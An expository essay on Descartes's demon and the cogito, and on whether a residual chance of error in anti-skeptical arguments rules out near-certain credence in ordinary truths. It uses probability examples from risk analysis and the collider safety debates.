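# Can a small chance of error rule out near-certainty about ordinary truths? Descartes's demon and the limits of anti-skeptical arguments

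## The demon and the argument from a remaining chance of error

Philosophical skepticism is the view that people do not know, or have no good reason to believe, much of what they ordinarily take for granted. Its most famous modern source is the French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650), who imagined that a powerful demon was deceiving him about the sky, the earth and his own hands. *The Genealogy of Demonology* (Leitz, 2022), a history of the demon argument, cites a survey in which only about 5% of philosophers accepted the skeptical conclusion.

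A milder argument is harder to dismiss. On this argument, there may be a good case against the demon, and people may be fairly sure of ordinary truths that almost nobody doubts in daily life, such as "I have hands" or "I am awake". But nobody is entitled to be 99.999% sure of them, the argument goes, because the case against the demon might contain a mistake.

### The doubts of the First Meditation

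Descartes set out his doubts at the start of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (published in Latin in 1641; translated into English by Ian Johnston in 2012). He wanted an unshakable foundation for the sciences, so he resolved to withhold assent from anything not entirely certain, just as if it were plainly false. A single reason for doubt was then enough to set an opinion aside. He later compared the method to tipping out a basket of apples and putting back only the sound ones, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* quotes at length.

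Newman (1994) observes in *Descartes on Unknown Faculties and Our Knowledge of the External World* that Descartes raises his doubts in order of increasing strength. He begins with the senses, which sometimes mislead people about things that are tiny or far away, and it is prudent not to trust completely anything that has deceived us even once. Descartes recognizes that this doubt is limited, since mistaking a distant figure for a friend is a poor reason to distrust one's eyes about the paper in one's hand. He is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, and he thinks that denying this would make him like madmen who believe they are kings or that their bodies are made of glass.

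Descartes then remembers that he has often dreamt of sitting by this fire when he was lying undressed in bed. His present experience seems more distinct than a dream, but he recalls that similar thoughts have fooled him in his sleep, and he finds no sure sign that tells waking from dreaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two doubts. One is that he may be dreaming now, which undermines any particular perception, such as that of the fire. The other is that even waking experience may never come from objects outside the mind, which puts the whole external world in question. Readers disagree about whether Descartes meant the second doubt as well as the first. The reference article *Dreaming, Philosophical Issues* notes that dreams are in one way a better reason to worry than demons, because everyone has them.

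Some beliefs seem to survive Descartes's dream argument. A painter who invents a siren still combines the limbs of real animals, and even a wholly new figure needs real colours. Descartes supposes that a dream must likewise draw on some simple materials, such as shape, number, place and time. Physics, astronomy and medicine are doubtful because they study composite objects. Arithmetic and geometry hardly depend on whether their objects exist in nature, and they appear safe, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

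Descartes turns to a belief he has held since childhood, that an all-powerful God created him. Such a God could have arranged for there to be no earth and no sky while everything seemed just as it does. He might also have made Descartes go wrong every time he adds two and three. Descartes considers the objection that a good God would not permit this. He replies that if constant deception is contrary to God's goodness, occasional deception should be too, yet people are sometimes deceived. He also has an answer for anyone who would rather give up belief in God than give up certainty. If he came about by fate, by chance or through a long series of causes, then the less powerful the cause, the more probable it is that he is so imperfect as to err all the time.

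Descartes introduces the malicious demon only after this, largely to help himself concentrate. His old opinions keep coming back out of habit. To resist them, he resolves to pretend for a while that they are all false, and that the sky, the earth, colours, sounds and his own body are illusions created by a supremely powerful and cunning spirit.

Leitz argues that, strictly, the demon does not cast doubt on arithmetic. Descartes mentions adding two and three in connection with God, while his list of the demon's illusions contains only external things and the body. Leitz traces the demon to Thomas Aquinas and Teresa of Ávila, whose demons could tamper only with matter and the bodily senses. God's power did extend to mathematics, since Descartes held that God had laid down its truths as a king lays down laws. Gary Hatfield instead reads the demon as the deceiving God under a name less likely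 to offend. The list of illusions favours Leitz, but Descartes calls the demon "supremely powerful" in the Latin, which fits poorly with a spirit confined to bodily tricks.

Either way, the doubt about arithmetic stands, because it doesn't depend on the deceiver's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the nature of the doubter's own mind, and the argument about fate and chance supports this, since it involves no deceiver. The doubt requires only that a mind could be built so that a false sum feels exactly as obvious as a true one, not that anyone could make two and three equal six. Checking the sum again would not help, because the check uses the same mind. From here on, "the demon" also covers this wider doubt, which matters for the milder argument because any reasoning against the demon relies on steps that seemed obvious to someone.

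Descartes begins his reply with the one belief he thinks no deceiver could make false, that he exists while he is thinking. His readers have since posed the problem in other ways. The best known is the brain in a vat, a brain kept alive without a body while a machine feeds it the experiences of a normal life. All of these are skeptical scenarios, situations in which most ordinary beliefs are false although experience seems normal. Leitz adds that no evidence can distinguish such a scenario from the real world. If an experience is equally probable whether or not someone is a brain in a vat, having it should not change that person's confidence about whether they are one. An anti-skeptical argument, which concludes that no skeptical scenario obtains or that people may be confident none does, therefore seems to need more than further experience, such as another look at one's hands.

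Descartes describes the opinions he sets aside as "still highly probable", in the older English version of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, and as far more reasonable to believe than to deny. He can pretend they are false because he is seeking knowledge and has no practical decision to make. He does not specify in the First Meditation how far "highly probable" falls short of "entirely certain".

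### Credence and odds

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. One way to measure it is through betting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* traces this idea to Bruno de Finetti and, in a more general form covering all preferences, to Frank Ramsey. For example, if a ticket pays $1 if Berlin is the capital of Germany and nothing otherwise, someone who considers 80 cents a fair price for it has a credence of 0.8 in that claim.

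Odds express a credence as the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. If *c* is the credence, the odds are *c*/(1 − *c*). This is also the largest number of dollars worth risking to win one dollar, because at that stake the expected gain, *c* × $1, equals the expected loss, (1 − *c*) times the stake.

A credence also implies an expected rate of error. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Infinite Certainty*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes good calibration as a match between confidence and results, so that 99 in 100 of the statements to which a person gives 99% should come true. The table shows the bets and the errors side by side.

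| Credence | Odds in favour | Share of such statements that may be false | Largest stake worth risking to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 | $99 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $9,999 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 1 in 100,000 | $99,999 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $999,999 |

In conversation, people might express any of the five credences in the table as "I'm sure", but they are very different commitments. Someone who makes a hundred judgments a day at 99%, and is well calibrated, will be wrong about once a day. At 99.999%, the same person will be wrong about once in a thousand days, or a little less than three years. A credence is extreme if it leaves a doubt of one in 100,000 or less, so extreme credences start at the fourth row. Credences equally close to 0 are also extreme, and apply to claims that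 someone is just as sure are false.

The last column assumes that each dollar matters as much as the next, but for most people losing $99,999 would be a disaster and gaining $1 would mean almost nothing. Someone may therefore refuse the bet because they fear ruin, without doubting at all that they have hands. The stakes are best read as a measure of how much confidence a credence represents, not as a guide to real decisions.

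### Knowing, being justified and being confident

"Can we be sure that there is no demon?" may be a question about knowledge, justification, or confidence. Textbook versions of Descartes tend to shift from one to another. OpenStax's *7.4 Skepticism*, for example, takes two steps that each need their own defence: from the claim that someone cannot rule out error to the claim that their beliefs are unjustified, and from there to the claim that they know nothing of the external world.

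Whether people *know* ordinary truths depends a good deal on what knowledge is. Infallibilists hold that knowledge requires grounds that leave no room for error, so a bare possibility of deception may be enough to rule it out. Fallibilists deny that knowledge requires such grounds. Knowledge also requires more than true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* describes a demon who gives a bodiless mind the experience of having hands in front of it, while dangling some real, unattached hands there. The victim's belief that there are hands in front of it is true, but the victim does not know it.

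According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes's doubts concern whether a belief is justified, meaning adequately supported, rather than how convinced we are of it. This distinction answers the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought people were only pretending when they doubted in philosophy what they did not doubt in their hearts. Descartes could agree that nobody of sound mind seriously doubts having a body and still ask whether the belief has enough support. For many writers, enough support falls well short of certainty, so a justified belief may still be open to some doubt.

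The remaining question is how confident a person may be, and the answer should be a number. In *Credence-First Skepticism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel proposes discussing skepticism in terms of degrees of confidence, or credences, because disputes over the word "know" distract from what is gripping about skeptical scenarios, the thought that they might really be true. On his account, someone who gives a 1% chance to being in a dream is already a moderate skeptic, since most people would put their credence in being awake at about 99.999999% or simply 100%. In *1% Skepticism* he reports a credence of about 1% in all radically skeptical scenarios combined, which would place him in the first row of the table.

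A person can be rightly confident of something without knowing it. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Clayton Littlejohn describes a hundred prisoners in a yard, of whom ninety-nine attack a guard. All anyone knows about one prisoner, Agnes, is that she was there. The right credence that she took part is close to 1, yet something seems to be missing that another kind of evidence, such as an eyewitness's report, would supply even if it left the credence lower. Littlejohn concludes that credences leave out much of what troubles people about skepticism. He may well be right, but his example also shows why confidence deserves separate treatment, since settling what people know about Agnes would not settle how confident they should be that she took part.

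The word "certain" is ambiguous in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological certainty, the state of being convinced, from epistemic certainty, which depends on a person's evidence and other grounds. Almost everyone is psychologically certain of having hands, and the milder argument does not dispute this. It concerns whether their grounds entitle them to be certain.

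### The residual-error argument

We will call this argument the residual-error argument, after the chance of error that remains once the best case against the demon has been made.

1. Confidence in an ordinary truth requires confidence that no skeptical scenario obtains.
2. That confidence rests on an anti-skeptical argument.
3. Every such argument has some chance of being wrong.
4. So credence in the ordinary truth can be no higher than the chance that the argument is right.

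The first step draws on what philosophers call a closure principle. In the version for degrees that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, if one claim entails another, a person is justified in believing the second at least as strongly as the first. Having hands entails not being a handless brain in a vat. A person who is entitled to 99.999% confidence in the hands must then be entitled to at least 99.999% confidence that the vat story is false. (The demon who dangles real hands is no threat here, because in that story it remains true that there are hands.)

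The third and fourth steps owe much of their appeal to a distinction Scott Alexander drew in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He separated the probability an argument gives its conclusion from the confidence that conclusion deserves when the argument may be mistaken. If we assumed that a proof that no demon exists was correct, its conclusion would have a probability of 1. But nobody should adopt that figure without considering how often such proofs turn out to be flawed.

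Suppose someone gives the best anti-skeptical argument a 99% chance of being right. According to the fourth step, their credence that they have hands should then be at most 99%, and it would be a mistake to bet more than $99 to win $1 on it. To reach 99.999%, they would need an argument with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. It is hard to think of a philosophical argument that anyone would claim is that reliable.

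All four steps have opponents. Fred Dretske opposed the first by denying the closure principle for knowledge, because a visitor to a zoo can have good evidence that the animals are zebras but none that they are not cleverly disguised mules. James Pryor opposes the second. He holds, in Leitz's summary, that the experience of having hands justifies the belief that one has them without any inference. This view was inspired by G. E. Moore, who, according to LSE's *G. E. Moore's hands vs radical scepticism* (2020), asked his readers whether the skeptic's valid argument or his own was more compelling. Descartes would reject the third step as it stands, because he thought he had demonstrations that leave no room for error. The dispute over the fourth is about arithmetic, because an argument can be wrong and its conclusion still true.

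## What the cogito secures and what it leaves in doubt

Descartes thought that some arguments leave no room for error. The first he gives, early in the Second Meditation, concludes that he exists. Philosophers call it the cogito, after the Latin *cogito, ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am". If he is right, the residual-error argument does not apply to at least one belief, and he may be able to base others on that belief.

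### Why a deceiver needs someone to deceive

In the *Meditations*, Descartes compares himself to Archimedes, who asked for a single fixed point from which to move the earth. He supposes that his memories are false, that he has no senses or body, and that there is no sky, no earth and no minds. He then asks whether he too might not exist, and answers that he must have existed if he convinced himself of something. He adds that even if a supremely powerful and cunning being is deceiving him at every moment, he must exist to be deceived. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is necessarily true whenever he utters it or conceives it.

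The demon cannot trick Descartes into believing falsely that he exists. To deceive people is to make them believe something false, and believing is a kind of thinking, so Descartes must exist to be deceived. The demon can give him the illusion of a fire when there is no fire, but someone must exist to have the illusion.

"Necessarily true" here means that Descartes cannot think he exists and be wrong. His existence is not a necessary truth in the way that two and three making five is, because he might never have been born.

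The guarantee is also narrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. No one else can be certain that Descartes thinks. Descartes himself cannot infer that he existed last Tuesday from remembering that he was thinking then, because he may only be dreaming that he was. He also cannot infer that he exists from "I am walking", because he may have no legs, but he can infer it from "I seem to be walking".

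### An inference or a thought that verifies itself

The famous wording "I think, therefore I am", which does not appear in the *Meditations*, suggests an inference from "I think" to "I exist". Descartes denied relying on the further premise that such an inference might seem to need, that whatever thinks exists. He told his critics that he recognized his existence by a simple intuition of the mind and did not deduce it by a syllogism. Margaret Wilson pointed out that this leaves room for a direct, non-syllogistic inference from "I think" to "I exist".

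In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka proposed a different reading, on which "I exist" verifies itself whenever someone thinks it but does not follow logically from "I think". He held that "I do not exist" is not a contradiction, but that nobody can think it and believe it to be true, because the act of thinking it defeats it. Saying aloud "I am not speaking" fails in much the same way.

If the cogito is an inference, either its premise or the step to its conclusion may be mistaken. Hintikka instead reads it as a thought that verifies itself and so depends on nothing else. But the thinker still needs some reasoning to notice that the thought verifies itself, so Hintikka's reading removes less of the risk of error than it first appears to.

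The readings may be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can find an inference self-evident as a whole, such as the one from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining" to "the street is wet". *Descartes' Flash of Insight*, an article defending the cogito, holds that Descartes discovered it in a single act of mind and presented it as an argument only for critics who had missed the point.

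### Thinking without a thinker

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, thought that even "I think" goes too far. We know only that there are sensations and thoughts, he wrote, and we should say "it thinks" as we say "it lightnings". Bertrand Russell agreed that Descartes was entitled only to "there are thoughts". McGinn, in *The Cogito*, puts the gap another way: if all I know is that some thoughts exist, their owner could be someone else. (Lichtenberg may have meant something milder. Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, takes him to be saying that thoughts often come to us without our producing them, which Descartes never denied.)

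*Descartes' Flash of Insight* sets out Bernard Williams's reply that thoughts without a subject could not add up to reasoning. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is cold. It does not follow that there is a thought that it is raining and cold, because the first thought might occur in Paris and the second in Lima. Something has to bring the two together, and Descartes's own reflections bring thoughts together all the time. This shows that thoughts must come in groups, but not that each group has an owner, since the thoughts in a group might be connected only to one another.

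A more promising reply gives the word "I" a weaker meaning. According to this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pain occurs from a point of view, and feeling it includes feeling that it is mine. If "I" stands only for that point of view, Descartes is not assuming that there is a soul. He admits that he does not yet know what this "I" is, and he leaves open whether it is the same thing as his body.

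Merlo, in *A defence of Lichtenberg*, doubts that introspection takes us even this far. He is responding to Christopher Peacocke, who argues in *Descartes Defended* (2012) that Descartes's step is sound. Peacocke holds that anyone who has the concept of thinking treats their own conscious thinking as a conclusive reason to judge "I am thinking". Merlo imagines a community of "poliselfists", who believe that every brain supports several selves that think jointly. A poliselfist who notices thinking going on judges "we are thinking". She understands "I" and "think" as well as anyone but has an unusual theory of selves. If her refusal to say "I" is reasonable, then saying "I" also depends on a theory of selves, which introspection cannot confirm.

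Merlo calls his defence conditional because he sets aside the disputed question of whether experience itself includes a self. If it does, the cogito may survive. The poliselfists can agree with Descartes that something exists and is having this experience, but they disagree with him about how many things are having it. "Something is thinking" therefore looks safer than "I am thinking", if "I" means a single, lasting person.

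### Whether the cogito leaves any room for error

The cogito could go wrong by relying on memory. Descartes has supposed that his memory deceives him, yet his reasoning takes time, and "if I convinced myself of something, I existed" is about the past. The final version, "I am, I exist", avoids this difficulty because it concerns only the moment at which he thinks it, but for the same reason the certainty does not last. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having no doubt at a given time from having a belief that will also withstand later doubts. If Descartes thinks back a minute later to having been certain that he existed, he is relying on his memory again. He can repeat the cogito, but each repetition establishes only that he exists at that moment.

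Another possible mistake is to read too much into "I exist". Someone may take "I" to mean a particular person with a name and a history, or "exist" to mean "be a thing that lasts". The cogito supports neither reading, and "I exist" is safer the less it is taken to mean.

The hardest case is a demon who interferes with reasoning itself. In *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes observes that people have been wrong about things they were perfectly certain of. In the Third Meditation he returns to the worry that his mind might be defective, and his examples include both the sum of two and three and his own existence. The doubt is indirect. He cannot help assenting to either claim while he attends to it, but when he considers that his mind might be defective, he can doubt whatever it judges true, as we would doubt every answer from a faulty calculator.

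Scholars disagree about whether Descartes meant this doubt to reach the cogito. Elsewhere in the Third Meditation he writes that what the "natural light" of reason reveals, including that he exists if he doubts, cannot be open to doubt in any way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he means only that he cannot doubt such things while attending to them. The texts seem to favour this reading, since he also says that he can never be quite certain of anything else until he knows whether there is a deceiving God.

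But the calculator comparison does not hold for "I exist". A faulty calculator may display a wrong sum, but if it displays the words "the screen is on", they are true however bad its circuits are. Similarly, a demon who ruins Descartes's reasoning could give him a terrible argument for his own existence, or make him feel sure of it for no good reason, but could not make the conclusion false.

One argument for giving "I exist" credence 1 is that nobody who has thought it has ever been wrong or could be, so someone who bet on it at any odds would never lose. A possible reply is that a guess may have an equally good record. If a difficult theorem is true, someone who guesses that it is could not have been wrong either, yet the guess does not deserve credence 1. The grounds for a belief must therefore count as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* describes the regress that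 follows: grounds can give a belief a probability of 1 only if they have a probability of 1 themselves, and so on without end, unless some belief has that probability without support from any other.

The cogito is an excellent candidate for such a belief, because the thought supports itself. But the thinker has to recognize that it does, and people can be mistaken about such things. Merlo quotes Peacocke's remark that a proof is a conclusive ground, although a report from far better mathematicians can rationally undermine one's confidence that it is a proof. Lichtenberg's and Russell's criticisms of the cogito might count as such a report. The case for credence 1 is therefore stronger for the bare thought "I exist", while one is thinking it, than for any philosophical account of why that thought is safe. Whether any belief can reasonably have credence 1 is a more general question, and the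 cogito is the most favorable example.

Even if Descartes gives the cogito credence 1, it establishes very little. It makes him certain of his existence only while he is thinking. He can also be certain that he is a thing that doubts, understands, wills, imagines and seems to see a light or feel heat, since the seeming is real even if there is no light. The cogito leaves in doubt whether he has hands, whether he existed yesterday, and whether two and three make five. We would also equally expect him to exist whether or not a demon is deceiving him, so his existence is no evidence against the demon. The cogito is therefore no counterexample to the claim that every anti-skeptical argument might be wrong, because it is not an anti-skeptical argument, and Descartes has to provide one separately.

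### From the cogito to God and the world

Descartes asks what makes the cogito certain and finds only a "clear and distinct perception" of what he is asserting. A perception is clear, he explains in the *Principles*, when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind. It is distinct if it is also so sharply separated from everything else that it contains only what is clear. His old beliefs about the earth and stars failed this test. He had clearly perceived only that ideas of them appeared in his mind, and had added the belief that these ideas came from things outside it.

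Descartes therefore proposes the rule that whatever he perceives very clearly and distinctly is true. He cannot yet rely on it, because a deceiver might have given him a mind in which falsehoods also seem clear and distinct. To establish the rule and justify believing in the physical world again, he argues roughly as follows.

1. He has an idea of a perfect being.
2. A cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so only a perfect being could have caused this idea, and God exists.
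3. Deception comes from some defect, so God is not a deceiver.
4. Since God is not a deceiver, whatever Descartes perceives clearly and distinctly is true.
5. God has given him a strong inclination to believe that his sensory ideas come from bodies, and no way to discover otherwise, so bodies exist.

The fourth step has to explain why God allows ordinary mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes answers that people err because their will reaches further than their understanding, and they freely assent to things they do not clearly perceive. He holds that those errors are their own fault. But he also holds that nobody can withhold assent from a clear and distinct perception while having it, so if one were false, the fault would be God's.

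An error could enter at any of these steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, provided that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For the whole chain to reach 99.999%, each step's chance of error could be only about 1 in 500,000. The figures for the whole chain are the chance that the argument succeeds, which is not the same as the chance that bodies exist. Descartes would refuse to assign such numbers, because he believed that he perceived every step clearly and distinctly. But few readers since have found the principle about causes as obvious as two and three making five, and by his own account even that sum was open to doubt at this stage.

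Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian, raised a different objection, which *The Cartesian Circle* reproduces. He asked how Descartes avoids reasoning in a circle if we are sure that clear and distinct perceptions are true only because God exists, and sure that God exists only because we clearly and distinctly perceive it. We would have to trust these perceptions before we could prove that they are true.

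Most scholars of Descartes think he can escape this charge of circularity. On one leading interpretation, he never uses the rule as a premise in proving that God exists. He accepts each step because he cannot help assenting to it while he perceives it clearly, and he derives the rule only at the end. This avoids the circle because a person can reason well without first proving that their reasoning is reliable.

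The reply becomes open to doubt once Descartes stops attending to the proof, because he then only remembers having found it convincing and can wonder whether a demon made it seem so. Michael Ayers asked what such a momentary triumph over skepticism would be worth. Lex Newman and Alan Nelson answer on Descartes's behalf that, after enough meditation, God's existence becomes as self-evident as the evenness of the number two. Descartes would then no longer need to remember a proof, because he could not conceive of a deceiving God.

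If that worked, Descartes would be unable to doubt, but we could still ask whether he was right. He considers a critic who suggests that what we are firmly convinced of might appear false to God or an angel, and so be "absolutely speaking, false". He replies that this should not bother us, because we neither believe it nor suspect it in the least. That may satisfy someone who wants peace of mind, but it does not help someone deciding how confident to be. As *Certainty* points out, being unable to doubt something is only a psychological fact unless there are good reasons behind it, and a demon could produce the same inability.

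### Moral and absolute certainty

In articles 205 and 206 of Part IV of the *Principles*, Descartes distinguishes two levels of certainty. Something is morally certain if it is certain enough for ordinary life, even though God's absolute power could make it false. The French version, as quoted in translation in *Certainty*, compares moral certainty to our certainty about practical matters "which we never normally doubt". For example, people who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, though everyone who told them so might have been lying. Absolute certainty requires that things could not possibly be other than we judge them to be. Descartes claims this certainty for mathematical demonstrations and for the existence of material things, in both cases because he holds that God is not a deceiver.

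It is harder to say how certain "I have hands" and "I am awake" are. If Descartes's argument succeeds, it is absolutely certain that bodies exist, but particular facts about them need more support. At the end of the Sixth Meditation, he dismisses his worry about dreaming because memory connects waking experiences, but not dreams, with the rest of life. He admits, though, that people who have to act cannot always stop to check so carefully, and that they often make mistakes about particular things. On his view, then, an ordinary truth needs both God and a careful check to be more than morally certain, so readers who reject his proofs of God are left with moral certainty.

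Descartes does not say how high a credence moral certainty involves, but another of his examples suggests it can be very high. Someone receives a coded message and guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet. The guess turns the whole text into sensible Latin. The writer might have used a different code and meant something else, so the reader is only morally certain of what the message says. Yet the longer the message, the less likely a wrong key is to make sense of all of it, and with a long enough message the chance of a mistake could be far below 1 in 100,000. Ordinary truths may therefore deserve extremely high credence even if they fall short of absolute certainty.

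## What follows if the anti-skeptical argument is wrong

Few readers today accept all five steps of Descartes's argument for the existence of bodies, and any replacement could also contain a mistake. We can use a little probability theory to check the fourth step of the residual-error argument, which caps credence in ordinary truths at the chance that the anti-skeptical argument is right.

### What a risk estimate leaves out

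People who estimate the risk of catastrophes face a similar problem. Suppose experts report that the probability of some disaster is one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls it naive to adopt that figure, because the experts may have made a mistake. The experts' figure is the probability of disaster given that their argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that all looked sound, many would probably have flaws.

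Either the argument is sound or it isn't, and the disaster could happen in both cases, so its total probability is the sum of two parts. With X for the disaster, A for the argument's being sound, and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, the formula is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Each product is the chance that a case arises multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. The formula is the law of total probability, which follows from the axioms of probability and so holds for any event and any argument. The experts have supplied only P(X|A), so readers have to estimate the other quantities themselves, but even crude estimates can change the result a great deal.

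In the example that Ord and colleagues give, the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. They also suppose that the disaster is unlikely even if there is a flaw, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. (They admit that their own correction could be mistaken, though they calculate that even serious doubt about it would not restore the original figure.)

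The correction matters only when the reported figure is extreme. If the experts had put the risk at 10%, allowing for a flaw might change it to 10.001%, which would make no practical difference. The residual-error argument therefore threatens 99.999% confidence in having hands but has little bearing on 90% confidence that a train will be on time.

### Applying the formula to the demon

Let S stand for "a skeptical scenario obtains" and A for "the anti-skeptical argument is sound". Suppose that the argument, if sound, rules skeptical scenarios out completely. P(S|A) is then zero, the first part of the sum disappears, and the formula becomes:

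P(S) = P(S|not A) × P(not A)

The table uses a 5% chance that the argument fails and a range of probabilities for a skeptical scenario if it does. The last column excludes more mundane ways of being wrong about an ordinary truth.

| P(S given that the argument fails) | P(S) overall | Highest credence left for an ordinary truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
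| One in a million | 0.000005% | 99.999995% |

The fourth step of the residual-error argument is correct only in the first row, where a mistake in the anti-skeptical argument would guarantee that there is a demon. But a failed argument for a claim does not make the claim false. A traveller who misreads a map and concludes that Rome is in Italy has reasoned badly but is still right. The step is invalid as stated because it leaves out the cases in which the anti-skeptical argument fails and people have hands anyway.

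The result hardly changes if a sound argument would make skeptical scenarios very improbable rather than rule them out. If P(S|A) is one in a million instead of zero, the probability in the third row rises from 0.05% to about 0.0501%. Almost all of that probability still comes from the possibility that the argument fails.

In physics, a safety argument has failed even though its conclusion held. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used cosmic-ray collisions in space to argue that the risk was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that it has about thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

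Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for the collider's safety after it had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, a stricter limit than the earlier one. Anyone who had taken the flaw as a sign of danger would have been wrong.

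The fourth step of the residual-error argument also treats doubts about a proof's premises as setting a minimum for doubt about its conclusion, when they actually set a maximum. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false, and they state a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. Suppose that a valid proof that bodies exist has five premises, each with a 1% chance of being false. The chance that there are no bodies is then at most 5%, and it may be far lower.

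Johnson (2017) makes the same point in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* about the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. One of the physicists who assessed its safety spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Johnson, a legal scholar, replies that the assessment is far more likely than that to be flawed, and that the chance of a flaw mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. But he adds that a flawed assessment would not imply that the collider is dangerous.

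A valid version of the fourth step would cap credence in an ordinary truth at 1 minus the product of P(not A) and P(S|not A). This rules out extreme credence only if the product is more than 1 in 100,000. P(S|not A) must then be more than 1 in 5,000 if the argument has a 5% chance of failing, and more than 1 in 1,000 if it has a 1% chance. Someone who trusts an argument at 99%, and thinks there would be a 1% chance of a demon if it failed, may be 99.99% confident of having hands, instead of the 99% that the original fourth step allowed.

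A defender of the residual-error argument might reply that P(S|not A) ought to be high. According to the second step, our confidence that there is no demon rests on the anti-skeptical argument, so if the argument fails, nothing supports that confidence. But losing a reason to reject the demon does not give us a reason to believe in it. The defender could then say that, without reasons either way, the probability should be 50%. That would limit credence in an ordinary truth to 97.5%, which is enough to rule out extreme credence. However, assigning 50% makes a substantial claim about how probable demons are, and the fallibility of arguments does not support it.

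*Advancing Certainty*, an essay by a forum writer called komponisto, objects to this kind of reasoning in general. Komponisto uses the name "quantitative Cartesian skepticism" for the view that a probability such as 1 in 10⁵⁰ is too confident for humans, since our model of the world could be wrong and we might even be brains in vats. Komponisto argues that we need reasons for the probability we assign to our model's being wrong, as we do for any other probability, and that vague uneasiness is not a reason. This seems fair, but it is easier to give reasons for one of the two factors than for the other. The long record of failed philosophical proofs is a good reason to give a new one at least a 5% chance of failing. We have no comparable record for estimating how likely a demon is if the proof fails.

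### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander explains his distinction with an election forecast. A statistical model gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and we know nothing else about the race. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside the argument is how confident we should be once we allow for the possibility that the political scientist was confused, the program had a bug, or a staff member swapped the candidates' chances when publishing them. Each of these errors happens more than once in a billion forecasts, so our confidence should be well below the model's figure.

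Alexander argues that such errors do not cancel out, even though a bug may instead have hidden the fact that the incumbent's real chance was 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Our prior, meaning our credence before we saw any forecast, was 50% that the incumbent would win. Only good information can justify moving far from the prior, and a flaw makes the information worse, so it takes us back towards 50%. He compares the forecast with a report from an insane person who has hallucinated an angel announcing the same odds. Nobody would adopt the angel's figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

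The errors also fail to cancel for a purely arithmetical reason. If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, as Ord and colleagues note, practically any other value would be higher. The true figure could be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by almost 1. With the demon, the imbalance is complete, because a sound proof would put the probability of a skeptical scenario at zero, and zero cannot be too high. The residual-error argument is therefore right that we should be less confident than an apparently watertight proof would make us, but wrong about how much less.

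This drop starts from the probability the argument gives, which may not be our original credence. A commenter on Alexander's post observes that someone may already believe a claim strongly for other reasons, and that priors on strange questions can be quite extreme. For example, a weak argument might give only a 90% probability that we have hands. If we found a flaw in it, we would have no reason to become less confident than we were before we heard it, and we might well have been more than 90% confident.

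Distrust of an argument also limits how much it can change our minds. Some people in the collider debate put the chance of disaster at around 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays had already caused a huge number of similar collisions without harm. Alexander thought it presumptuous to be more than 99% confident in such a simple argument in such a complicated field. An argument that we trust at 99% can reduce the probability of a claim at most about a hundredfold. Even if the argument would reduce that probability to zero if sound, there is a 1% chance that it fails and leaves the original probability unchanged.

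An argument with a 1% chance of being wrong can reduce our credence in skeptical scenarios by at most a factor of 100, so our final credence depends on our initial one. Someone who starts at 50% can get down to 0.5%, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 can get down to 1 in 100,000, which is low enough for extreme credence in ordinary truths. The first person would need a much more reliable argument to become that confident.

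Alexander's most extreme example of ignoring the outside view is a creationist who calculated that the chance of a living cell assembling at random was about 1 in 10 to the power of 4,478,296. The arithmetic was probably correct, but the figure applied only to one imagined process, in which the cell's proteins fall into place by chance. The creationist took it for the probability that life could arise at all without God. He should have added a term for the possibility that his calculation did not apply.

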